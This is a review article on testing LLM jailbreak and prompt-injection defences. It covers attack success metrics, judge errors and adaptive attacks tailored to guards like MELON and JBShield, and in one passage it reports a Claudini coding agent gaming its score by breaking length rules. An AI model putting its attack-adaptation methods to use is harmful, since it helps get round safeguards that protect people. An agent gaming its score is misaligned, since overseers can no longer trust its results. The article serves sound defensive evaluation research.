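# Testing jailbreak defences: unknown attacks, missing baselines and fair adaptive comparison

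## Jailbreaks, defences and how success is scored

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a chemical weapon or for an email that tricks people out of their passwords. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A defence is anything the developer adds to the model or around it to stop jailbreaks. Researchers develop both and test each against the other.

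Developers can test a defence only on attacks that already exist, but the attack they should worry about is one devised after the defence goes into service. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, attributes this problem to coverage. Guard models, which are separate classifiers that block inputs or outputs they judge harmful, learn from collections of past attacks, and the possible jailbreaks are hard to list in advance. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a small example. SAGE, a published defence with a reported success rate of 99%, held against each component of a new attack on its own but failed when the components were combined.

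People who invent an attack can test it only against defences that predate it. So when the attack succeeds, they cannot easily tell whether it is hard to stop or whether nobody has tried to stop it yet.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, one where the attacker is the system's own user, that aims to get round restrictions on what the model may output. In a prompt injection, as most people now use the term, a third party's text hijacks the model. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email might follow instructions planted in a message and forward the user's files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from an injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

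People often confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, still class the jailbreak as one form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain the confusion in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques. A jailbreak is defined by its goal (forbidden content) and an injection by its mechanism (untrusted text that overrides trusted instructions), so a single attack can be both. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak. The difference matters for testing because a defence that marks which parts of the input come from the user and which from outside does nothing when the user is the attacker.

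### Where a defence can sit

Luo and Han describe a defended system as a pipeline. It starts with training, when a developer might fine-tune the model on known attacks, each paired with a refusal. Once the model is in service, an input guard screens each prompt, for instance with a filter that blocks strings too improbable for a person to have typed. Input modification lets the prompt through but changes what the model receives, perhaps by adding a safety reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Inference-stage defences act inside the model while it generates its answer, for example by steering its choice of words away from a harmful continuation. A second model may then revise the draft. Finally, an output guard, such as the classifier LlamaGuard, checks the question and the finished answer together and withholds the answer if it classifies the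 exchange as harmful.

Where a guard is placed determines what text it can check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes how attackers got past a pair of guards, one that checked only prompts and one that checked only answers. Some attackers scattered the request through a long, harmless text. Others had the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. The remedy was a guard that checks the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new guard. That is about half the rate, but the new guard's rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only two finds.

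A model behind a guard can also refuse requests itself, and published figures usually add the two kinds of refusal together. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately, using three set-ups that a results table would describe in the same words. They put the guard model WildGuard in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When the requests were in encoded text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45% of the refusals. When the requests were pictures of text, the guard blocked none because it doesn't take images. When the guard was given the plain request behind the encoding, which no guard in real service could read, it blocked 98.

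A guard may account for only a small share of refusals because the model behind it already refuses most attacks. The guard's share matters more when the model is weak. On one model that readily answered harmful requests presented as pictures, a guard that could read images cut successful attacks from 60% to 2%, while two text-only guards left the rate at 60%.

### Families of attack and kinds of access

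Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey, sort jailbreaks into seven types, and NIST has a similar list. Most of what follows concerns six families:

- Hand-written framings wrap the request in a role, a story or a rule of style that sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training.
- Encodings put the request into a cipher or a less common language that the model understands but its safety training did not cover.
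- Repeated sampling sends the same request, or slightly altered copies, many times and keeps any answer that gets through.
- Search by another model has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure.
- Gradient search uses a model's internal numbers to compute which characters, added to the request, make compliance likelier.
- Many-turn conversations begin harmlessly and approach the request by degrees.

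These families need different kinds of access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box systems that also return word probabilities from the stricter case where the system returns only text. Gradient search needs white-box access and a lot of computing. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some suffixes found on an open model also work on closed ones, so a company's model can still be vulnerable even if its weights are secret.

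Access is one part of the threat model, which sets out the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. A success rate means little unless the reader knows the threat model. Luo and Han, for example, allow only single-turn, black-box attacks by the user. Xu and colleagues include white-box attackers but exclude attacks that fine-tune the target or write the start of its answer.

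Anthropic's testers have a more demanding aim, the universal jailbreak, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target queries in a domain. Their headline result uses a stricter standard. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. No attack did so against an earlier version in the bounty programme either, but testers found five that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the undefended model's detail. Those five appear to meet the definition of a universal jailbreak.

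### The attack success rate

Nearly every paper in the field reports an attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer) ÷ (harmful requests tried)

The name misleads a little, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the formula counts requests and says nothing of how many attacks went into each. Suppose the attacker tries each of D requests N times, and let I(d, n) be 1 if attempt n at request d succeeds and 0 if it fails. Luo and Han set out two common ways of adding up:

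Average ASR = (sum of I(d, n) over all requests and attempts) ÷ (D × N)

ASR at N = (number of requests with I(d, n) = 1 for at least one n) ÷ D

A third variant counts a request as broken if any one of several versions of the attack succeeds.

Take 100 requests and ten attempts at each, 1,000 attempts in all, of which 100 succeed. Suppose ten of the requests yield seven times each, thirty yield once each, and sixty never yield. The average ASR is 10%. The ASR at 10 is 40%, from exactly the same data. With the successes spread differently, the gap can vanish or become as wide as it can be:

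| How the 100 successes fall | Average ASR | ASR at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests yield on every attempt | 10% | 10% |
| 10 requests yield 7 times, 30 yield once | 10% | 40% |
| All 100 requests yield once | 10% | 100% |

If attempts at a request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which an attack that only varied the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The sampling attack was scored on 392 answers per request, while GCG was scored on one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. *Depth, Not Breadth* advises reporting success at a stated budget alongside success per attempt for the same reason. A defence that cuts p from 2% to 1% halves the success rate per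 attempt, but lowers the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts only from 99.96% to 98%.

Plain requests, with no attack at all, also show the effect. Luo and Han sent 100 of them repeatedly to several models. On Vicuna, an early open model, the share answered at least once was 58% after 5 tries, 83% after 15 and 98% after 80. On Llama 2 it rose from 4% to 9%. Chouldechova and colleagues also resampled plain requests on a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, and got 83%. The two teams used different judges and requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues made the model's output much more random. By their own account, their set of 160 requests, borrowed from an earlier benchmark, included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. No model has a reason to refuse such questions, so some of that 83% is probably not jailbreaking.

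The ASR of a defended system also depends on whether the attacker adapted to the defence. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) notes that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. Estimating the worst case requires adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested.

A system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR needs to be reported with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they pair a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Developers can also measure on live traffic, where Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and its predecessor refused 0.38%.

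### Judges and their errors

A judge, either a person or a program, has to decide whether I(d, n) is 1. Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal G, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the model's answer. Xu and colleagues add that the judge should compare the answer with the original goal, since the disguised prompt may no longer resemble that goal.

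The crudest way to judge a jailbreak, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. In 2024, Chao and colleagues tested judges on 300 examples they had labelled, mostly by a vote of three experts. Keyword matching agreed with the labels 56% of the time and called 64% of the harmless examples jailbreaks. The best language models they tried as judges agreed with the labels about 90% of the time, close to the rate of about 95% at which the experts agreed with one another. For a while, these results seemed to settle the question of how to judge jailbreaks.

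*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reopened the question of how reliable automatic judges are. Using 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack, it found that common judges did little better than chance. The annotators saw only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the finding does not contradict the older 90% figure. It does, however, apply to the cases that determine an ASR. Judge errors distort the results of repeated sampling most. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 independent harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of being credited with a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore multiplies each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison,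 this moved the repeated-sampling attack from first place to last. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors in both directions affect the ASR. If the true rate is α, and the judge labels a share t of real successes and a share f of failures as successes, then the expected measured rate for single attempts is tα + f(1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs (t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the second).

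The formula can also check reported error margins. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that works over long conversations, estimates that its judge counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones, and concludes that its ASR is off by about 2.5 percentage points. The formula gives an error that small only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. An attack that never worked would score 12%, and one that worked 90% of the time would score 78%. The same judge also guides the attack as it runs, so the search could find answers that the judge counts as successes but that have no practical use.

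Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight scoring methods on the same set of answers and found that the widely used StrongREJECT caught only 26% of the real successes.

Human checking removes some of this, and Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand. But people need a rule, and the rules differ between papers. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer to the malicious request. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as success, even if the answer had caveats or its instructions would not have worked in practice. Cunningham and colleagues have language models score each answer against a checklist and require at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. An evasive, half-wrong reply could count as a success under the second rule but not the other two. Such replies are common enough to matter,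 because disguising a request tends to make the model worse at the task. On a test of graduate-level science, two disguises of the kind that beat Anthropic's older guards cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively.

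## Adaptive attacks and why fixed test sets mislead

Researchers who say they tested a defence against attacks may mean any of three things. In a static test, the tester replays attacks written before the defence existed or without regard to it. *TERM* (2026), a defence paper from November, for example, used the same jailbreaks from seven families against every defence on a given model, so that differences in the results would come from the defences and not from luck in the choice of prompts. In October, the industry consortium MLCommons published a static test for general use, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Its single-turn attacks come from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and MLCommons keeps them secret, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

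A generic search goes further, because it computes new inputs for the system under test. The tester runs a published algorithm, such as GCG, unchanged. GCG then optimises only for the model's compliance, even when the defence is a detector that examines something else. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model to search for attacks. This method does react to the defence, because the attacking model receives each reply and can find weaknesses by trial and error.

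In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out what the defence measures or changes and redesigns the attack to counter it. For example, the attacker can add a detector's score to the quantity that the search minimises.

How robust a defence appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Circuit Breakers is a defence that trains a model to interrupt its internal processing of harmful content. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran the GCG attack against it without adapting the attack to the defence, and none of 100 requests produced a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues adapted a search to the defence and reached a 100% success rate. The two tests used different requests, judges and budgets, so the gap does not measure the effect of adaptation alone.

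### Kerckhoffs's principle and the image classifiers

The case for adaptive tests is much older than language models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Nasr and colleagues draw on this tradition when they say that anyone testing a defence should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Designs leak, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal from what a system refuses, so a defence that works only until somebody studies it can fail without warning.

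Most of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that a classifier mislabels because of changes a person can hardly see. By 2017 several teams had proposed detectors for such pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors under three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The attacker either did not know the detector existed, knew its type and how it was trained, or knew everything about it, including its parameters.

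All ten detectors failed. One, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the altered pictures from an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, altering the pictures only about 10% more than before. In effect, the detector had learned to recognise pictures made by one attack procedure, and a modest change to that procedure was enough to evade it. Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious way of adapting an attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so the attacker had to choose carefully which quantity to minimise.

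A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference, and presented as secure against attackers with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. The usual attack on an image classifier computes which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, makes a small change, and repeats. If the defence adds a random transformation, or a processing step that has no usable derivative, the attack can no longer compute a reliable direction. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues dealt with randomness by averaging the directions over many random draws, and used a smooth approximation to compute the direction through steps that had no derivative. With these and similar changes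 they broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions set in the defences' own papers.

The same study lists signs that an attack is failing because of its own flaws rather than the strength of the defence. An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information, so should never do worse than an attacker with less. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attack allowed to change an image without limit should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the tester should fix the attack before concluding that the defence works.

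By 2020 researchers were expected to test image defences with adaptive attacks, and they routinely reported doing so. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

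Few image defences have survived adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training, in which the developer generates new attacks against the model throughout its training, still holds up in experiments. But the method scales poorly to large models, does not protect against kinds of alteration outside the training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

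### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers who moved from images to language models mostly left these habits behind. They found that researchers who propose a defence test it either by replaying old prompts or by running generic algorithms on small budgets. Their study retests 12 defences with attacks fitted to each. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and the paper appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

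All the attacks follow one loop: propose some inputs, score how close each comes to success, keep the best, and use those to propose better ones. The study uses four kinds of search, which differ in how they come up with proposals:

- The team used gradient search against one defence only and considers it unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model proposes inputs and reads the defended system's replies, and training shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
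- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each task.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows results from adaptive attacks and, where the study gives them, results from fixed attacks.

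| Group | Defences | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (extra instructions to the model) | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
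| Filters (guard models), with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 15%, 26%, 28% and 0% | 90%, 94%, 90% and 71% |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel, 23% for MELON with Llama 3.3 | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The fixed-attack figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the defences' own papers. The rest come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants that use tools.

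MELON shows most clearly how much attackers gain from knowing how a defence works. It runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, the instruction for them must have come from text planted in the data, and MELON raises the alarm. Fixed attacks had a 23% success rate. On the same model, an evolutionary search that knew nothing about MELON's design succeeded on 76% of tasks, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the normal run. Once the search had the paper and the implementation, it quickly produced texts designed to stay inactive in the second run, and succeeded on 95%. Persistent searching therefore accounted for more of the rise than knowledge of the defence did.

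People did better than the automated search, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. But the 100% pools everyone who tried, and the search had only a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. On the other hand, participants did not know whether a defence was in place.

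The study covers jailbreaks less than its title implies. It tested ten of the 12 defences only against prompt injections, and the human competition was also limited to prompt injections. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper, using the attack that looked most promising, so the 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for StruQ measure different things. A high figure shows that a defence can fail, but a lower one may only mean that the search for attacks stopped too early.

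### From a near-zero score to "robust"

When authors infer from a low benchmark score that their defence is robust, they rely on more premises than they usually state:

1. Almost none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against the defended system.
2. The defence is what stopped them.
3. The defence does not owe its success to having met these attacks, or close relatives of them, during its design.
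4. The attacks that the system will meet in service resemble those in the benchmark.
5. Therefore almost no attack in service will succeed.

The low score is usually accurate, apart from the judge's errors, but a control run without the defence is needed to check whether the defence caused it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, yet the evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of tasks. When the team added each of seven defences to the model, the fixed attacks scored 0% every time. A developer who ran only the fixed attacks, and only with a defence in place, could have credited any of the seven with a perfect result. A defence may also score well because its developers already knew the attacks. A secret test set like that of MLCommons helps with this, and so does keeping some attacks out of the design process.

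A fixed test set is a poor guide to future attacks because attackers change what they send, so later attacks may not resemble the ones tested. In most of machine learning, it is harmless to assume that future inputs will resemble the test set. Photographs of cats, for example, do not change when somebody builds a better cat detector. But attackers drop what fails and keep what works. If a defence blocks everything in a benchmark, however good the benchmark is, any attack that eventually succeeds will be one the benchmark did not contain.

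The point can also be put in symbols. Let s(a, D) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence D, let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let B be the benchmark, a small part of A. The benchmark measures the average of s(a, D) over B. A determined attacker is looking for the maximum over A. Since B lies inside A,

average of s(a, D) over B ≤ maximum of s(a, D) over B ≤ maximum of s(a, D) over A.

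A high average therefore proves that a strong attack exists. A low average puts no ceiling on the maximum over A.

Some attackers copy a prompt from the internet, try it and give up. Their prompts are roughly the kind that benchmarks contain, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against these attackers. A score on a fixed test set is a fair estimate of protection against them, at least until someone more skilled publishes an attack that works and they copy it.

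Google had a similar experience with its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that small, subtle changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on a static test set. The original figures can still be accurate for the tests that produced them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several published defences with an attacker who knows each of them, and describes the results as what a harder test yields, "not a correction of the original papers".

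### When a defence's own authors adapt the attack

An adaptive test is only as good as the attack it uses. The JBShield defence checks inside the model for two signals, one that accompanies harmful content and one that accompanies jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. *JBShield* (2025) tested the defence against three types of adapted attack, with 50 prompts for each model, and reported "exceptional robustness". It reported a 0% success rate for the adapted version of GCG on a Llama 3 model.

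Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, returned to that model. The earlier paper had not described its adapted attack in detail and they found no public code for it, so they built their own in stages. Unmodified GCG did not get past the detector. An attack aimed only at the model's tendency to refuse had a success rate of at most 6%, because the detector caught nearly everything it produced. Adding a term that suppresses the signal for harmful content raised the success rate to 53.4%. The jailbreak signal stayed fully active throughout, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are strong.

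The 53.4% success rate counts only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate, so it needs correcting before any comparison with other success rates. Over all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 47. A simpler version, aimed only at the harmful-content signal, succeeded on 50% of 94 candidates, which is also 47. The final attack therefore succeeded on no more requests than the simpler one, although the paper presents it as stronger. The main finding still holds, because a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0% failed on nearly half the requests. On JBShield's own test requests, the attack succeeded on 46 out of 100.

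Derya and Sunar also propose their own defence. When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded at most 7% of the time, using thirteen times as much computation. That result is encouraging, but JBShield's developers reported a similar one in 2025. Authors know their defence better than anyone, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But a failed attack also gives authors the result their paper needs, so they have little reason to keep trying. The 7% figure will be stronger evidence once other researchers have tried to break the defence.

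### Adaptation and repetition

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a benchmark with an adaptive attacker. One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios about the security of AI agents, which cover prompt injection and manipulation as well as jailbreaking. The attacker reads each reply and can change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defender treats every message as a new conversation. If only the attacker's first message counts, 0 to 1% of attacks succeed, compared with 8.3 to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

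Some of the rise may come from repetition rather than adaptation, because 15 rounds give the attacker 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who never saw a reply would succeed at least once 14% of the time. With a 0.5% chance, the figure would be 7%. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to add a condition in which the attacker sends 15 opening messages without seeing any replies. Comparing the results would show how much seeing the replies helps the attacker. A first-turn score understates a persistent attacker's success whether the rise comes from adaptation or repetition.

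The benchmark also shows that a single adaptive attacker can miss many successful attacks. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they had up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three had found alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 8.3%, but in one scenario 60% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 7% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A developer or attacker who looked only at averages across scenarios would have missed this weakness.

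### The attacker with unlimited computation

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, without trying to limit its use. Limbach and colleagues call the amounts unrealistic and add that the method must be fitted by hand to each defence and needs access to proprietary models. Developers also watch for people who send streams of probing queries, which limits real attackers in ways that a laboratory test leaves out. Limbach and colleagues ran into this monitoring when OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they held a research access grant.

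Nasr and colleagues reply that they are asking whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that many real-world systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they see no reason to give the same credit to a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours.

Their data provide a better answer, at least for the evolutionary search. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. One person could send that many in an afternoon. The reinforcement-learning attack takes much more effort, with 32 sessions of up to five rounds for each sample, in addition to training the attacker model, so the objection is stronger there. The study tested both of its jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, with reinforcement learning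 and not the evolutionary search, so it shows that these defences can fail but not that an attacker can break them with little effort.

The reply also omits the value of delay. A defence that makes attacks take more effort does some good even if it eventually fails, and the verdict "broken" does not record this. PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, though it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model without MELON and 0.4% with it. Some attackers would give up at that point. Whether the ones who matter would give up depends on their resources, so a test that sets no attack budget cannot settle the question.

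### Could one standard attack replace the tailored ones?

A tailored attack takes skill and time to build, and two teams seldom build it the same way, so their results are hard to compare. Image researchers had the same problem until Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It combines several different attacks that need no tuning, so anyone can run it on a new classifier and get a comparable result. Limbach and colleagues credit standard attacks like it with largely solving the evaluation problem for images.

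That seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues' claim, made the same year, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The two claims are compatible if a standard attack serves as a minimum test. It can show that a classifier is broken, but a classifier that passes still needs to be tested with a tailored attack.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a precise goal, which is to produce a wrong label while staying within a small distance of the original picture, and it can change pixels by tiny amounts in whichever direction helps. Text comes in separate tokens, which can't be adjusted so finely. A defended system may also chain several models and filters together in a way that blocks gradients, and deciding whether an attack worked requires a fallible judge. An early attempt, *AutoJailbreak* (2024), combined existing jailbreak methods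 into an ensemble, also named AutoAttack, and used it to test its own defence, which held up on almost all the models tried. The ensemble did not become a standard, and in June 2026 Limbach and colleagues wrote that language models still had no equivalent of the image researchers' tool.

Limbach and colleagues propose a method that trains a language model to write attacks. In each cycle, the model proposes inputs, a judge scores the target's answers, and training favours the inputs whose answers scored higher. The method only needs to send text and read replies. Since the replies come from the whole system, including its filters, the attack adjusts to a defence even if nobody has studied it. Limbach and colleagues call this "adapting" and reserve "adaptive" for attacks that a person designs against a particular defence.

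With 512 attempts per request, their attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 72% of requests it had not trained on, compared with 25% for the best earlier method tested. With a guard model added, the figures were 57% and 20%. These are large gains for an attack that involves no study of the defence, but its success rates are still below the 100% that Nasr and colleagues reached with their adapted search. The two tests differ in several ways, but a developer would be unwise to assume that the standard attack will find every weakness a tailored one would.

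It is also unclear how much of the attack's strength comes from adapting. Limbach and colleagues tried it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose operator does not disclose how its filter works. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests when trained against that system, and on 92.5% when trained only on a different, open model. They suggest that the attacker learned more from the open model because more of its attempts succeeded during training. In other tests, versions trained on weakly defended models did badly against strongly defended ones, so a tester could not rely on one ready-trained attacker for every system. The scores come from the same automated judge that guided the training. When one of the team labelled a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated success rates fell, although the new attack kept its lead.

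*Claudini* (2026) uses coding agents such as Claude Code to invent attacks automatically. The agents were given a library of more than 30 published gradient attacks, a scoring script and a fixed computing budget, and they wrote and tested new algorithms in a loop. One target was an open guard model from OpenAI. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the guard, compared with 48% for the best existing method. *Claudini* proposes that a defence should at least withstand such an agent before anyone claims it is robust.

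The proposal has limits as a general standard. The attacks need the target's weights, so only the developer could run them on a closed model. The agents mostly recombined known methods and tuned their settings. In one run, after the agent stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began to game the score, for example by making its attack strings longer than the rules allowed. The apparent gains did not carry over to unseen requests, so someone has to check what such an agent has done.

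It is also unclear how well agents can attack a defence whose weakness lies in its logic, as JBShield's did. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark that asks agents to break 75 image defences. The best agents broke 21% of the defences from real research and 75% of those written as exercises. *Claudini* presents its own results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, and the older AutoAdvExBench figures are probably a lower bound too.

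If one of these attacks does become standard, developers will tune their defences to stop it. Nasr and colleagues say that automated attacks should not become a target like this. A defence trained to stop one algorithm may learn to recognise only that algorithm's output, as the digit detector did in 2017.

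## Testing a defence on attacks kept out of its design

A defence may recognise only the attacks it trained on, and one way to check this is to keep some attacks out of training and test the defence on them later. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers. At the time, most researchers trained and tested their models on the same attack, which could change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε. Real attackers don't have to keep to that limit. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

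They trained 48 models against eight attacks at various strengths. To test models that had met only the standard attacks, they used six others, including ones that warp the picture or cover it with artificial fog or snow. For each attack A they computed a score over six strengths:

Score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies reached by models trained on A)

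A model that scores 100 resists the attack as well as models that trained on it. These are some of the results for the standard attack:

| ε in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score on the attack used in training | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
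| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training on one attack helped against the others. But as ε increased from 4 to 32, the score on the known attack rose by 16 points while the score on the unseen attacks fell by more than 10. A developer who checked only the known attack would have picked a model that scored lower on unseen ones.

The result also depends on the strength of the held-out attack. One model seemed to withstand warping when the distortions were small but failed when they were larger. A tester who had used only small distortions would have reported that the defence generalised.

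### What counts as unseen

An attack is unseen if it played no part in designing, training or tuning the defence, which is a stricter condition than being absent from the training data. Kang and colleagues likewise define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the defence's designer. A designer who reads the literature knows the published attacks, so in most tests the designer already knew about the attacks, even though they were kept out of the training data.

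Attacks can also be new to different degrees:

- **A new prompt from a known family.** The defence trained on role-play prompts and now meets a different one.
- **A new family.** The defence trained on role-play prompts and now meets text computed from the model's gradients.
- **A new channel or number of turns.** The defence learned from single text messages and now meets a picture, or a conversation of twenty messages.
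- **An attack invented after the defence was finished.** Nobody could have designed the defence with it in mind.

An attack further down the list is not always harder to stop, since a new attack may be a small variation on an old one. The list also doesn't specify whether the test is static or adaptive.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A tester who has attacks from several families can use each in turn as the unseen one:

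1. Sort the attacks into families by how they work, before looking at any results.
2. Divide the harmful requests into one set for building the defence and another for testing it.
3. Set one family aside and build the defence with the rest. This includes choosing its thresholds and other settings.
4. Freeze the defence and run the missing family against it on the test requests. Run the same attacks on the undefended model, and run harmless prompts on the defended one.
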